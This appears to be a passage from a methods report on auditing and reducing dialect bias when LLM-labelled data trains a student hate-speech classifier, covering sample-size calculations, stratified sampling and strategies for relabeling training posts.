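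On four education tasks, such as rating how well a teacher builds on a student's remark, GPT-5 made fewer errors than GPT-3.5. Almost all the improvement was in the share of error attributed to the model, while the share attributed to ambiguity changed by less than one point. The formula itself produces much of this pattern, although Xu and colleagues take it as support for their method. If people are wrong on 10% of texts and an LLM's error rate falls from 30% to 20%, the share attributed to ambiguity falls only from 7.5 to 6.7 points, whatever caused the improvement.

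The test also compares error rates without checking whether people and the LLM were wrong about the same texts. If the new annotators don't know the dialect, the test will count their misreadings as ambiguity, and the project may decide that a correctable bias is unavoidable. The test is more useful with annotators who speak the dialect, but even then it can't show whose judgement should define the gold label.

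### How many labels does an audit need?

An audit for dialect bias compares false positive rates, so only harmless texts count. Suppose a student classifier wrongly flags 10% of harmless posts in one dialect and 20% in another. Researchers often plan a study to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. The number of harmless texts needed in each dialect is then:

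7.85 × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.80) / 0.10² ≈ 197

The 7.85 comes from the chosen significance level and chance of detection, and the 0.10 in the denominator is the gap. If a tenth of posts are hateful, people must label about 219 posts per dialect to find 197 harmless ones.

| False positive rates | Gap | Harmless texts per dialect | Posts to label per dialect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 15% | 10 points | 138 | 154 |
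| 10% and 20% | 10 points | 197 | 219 |
| 20% and 30% | 10 points | 291 | 324 |
| 10% and 15% | 5 points | 683 | 759 |

A project should draw a separate sample from each language and dialect. If a dialect makes up a tenth of the corpus, a simple random sample would need about 2,190 labels to include 219 posts in that dialect, while separate samples of 219 posts from each of two dialects need only 438 labels. Separate samples also work with DSL, because the researcher knows each post's chance of selection. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas and software to calculate how many human labels a study needs when it combines them with LLM labels. Treating LLM labels as human ones in this calculation overstates the study's statistical power.

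The same sample can test both the LLM and the student. If the LLM's false positive gap is 10 points and the student's is 15, the student has probably amplified the bias. The sample must stay out of the training data, or the student will seem better than it is because it has already seen the texts.

A test that uses matched pairs, like Törnberg's, needs fewer texts. The researcher counts how often the classifier flags only one version of a harmless post. If 12% of pairs are flagged only in the first dialect and 2% only in the second, about 108 pairs are enough to detect the 10-point gap. But matched pairs can't reveal errors that arise because people in the two groups write about different things.

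Testing models in other languages on machine-translated English posts is risky because it can understate the drop in accuracy. Du and colleagues gave models the same reading questions in Tamil, translated by people or by an LLM. Accuracy was 15.3 points lower than in English on the human translations but only 6.2 points lower on the LLM translations.

### Changing what the student learns

With 1,000 human labels, auditing 219 posts in each of two dialects leaves about 560 labels for improving the training data. Speakers of each dialect should use these to relabel training posts containing words or topics that keep appearing in the audit's false positives, because relabeling posts at random would barely affect a rare dialect.

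Suppose 250 training posts contain "finna", of which 225 are harmless and 25 hateful, and the LLM has labelled them all hateful. Speakers relabel a random 50 and find 45 harmless. If the word is the student's only clue, the result depends on what happens to the other 200 labels:

| Treatment | "Harmless" weight | "Hateful" weight | Probability of "hateful" the student learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the 50 labels only | 45 | 205 | 82% |
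| Also count each human label ten times | 450 | 250 | 36% |
| Discard the other 200 labels | 45 | 5 | 10% |
| Relabel all 250 posts | 225 | 25 | 10% |

If the 50 labels were only replaced, the student would still flag every post containing the word. Reweighting, which counts human labels more heavily, changes the student's decision once each one counts more than five times, but its estimated probability that such a post is hateful is still too high. Discarding the unchecked labels gives the right probability and requires a fifth as many human labels as relabelling everything, but it leaves the student fewer examples of how people use the word. To catch the 10% of these posts that are hateful, the student must also learn from the other words in them.

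Real student models use many clues at once, so this arithmetic is only a guide to what to try. Lukasik and colleagues improved a student model by reducing its teacher's influence on the classes the teacher handled badly, but they tested this on photographs. Du and colleagues trained large models on correctly labelled examples in other languages. A few thousand examples reduced large accuracy losses but did not eliminate them, and adding more than about 2,000 helped little. The study did not compare dialects or start from an LLM's biased labels.

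The main tests of DSL and PPI measured totals and differences between groups, without training a student on corrected labels. Lu and Smith trained students after replacing some LLM labels with human ones, but reported no results by dialect. It is therefore unclear how many corrected labels it takes to remove a dialect gap from a student, or whether correcting the bias against one word leaves the student just as biased against others.

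A project can test this on its own data by training the student several times with the correction and several times without it, then comparing false positive rates on the audit posts. With 219 posts per dialect, the audit would usually detect a 10-point gap between dialects. If the correction reduced the rates to 15% and 10%, it would detect the remaining 5-point gap only about a third of the time.
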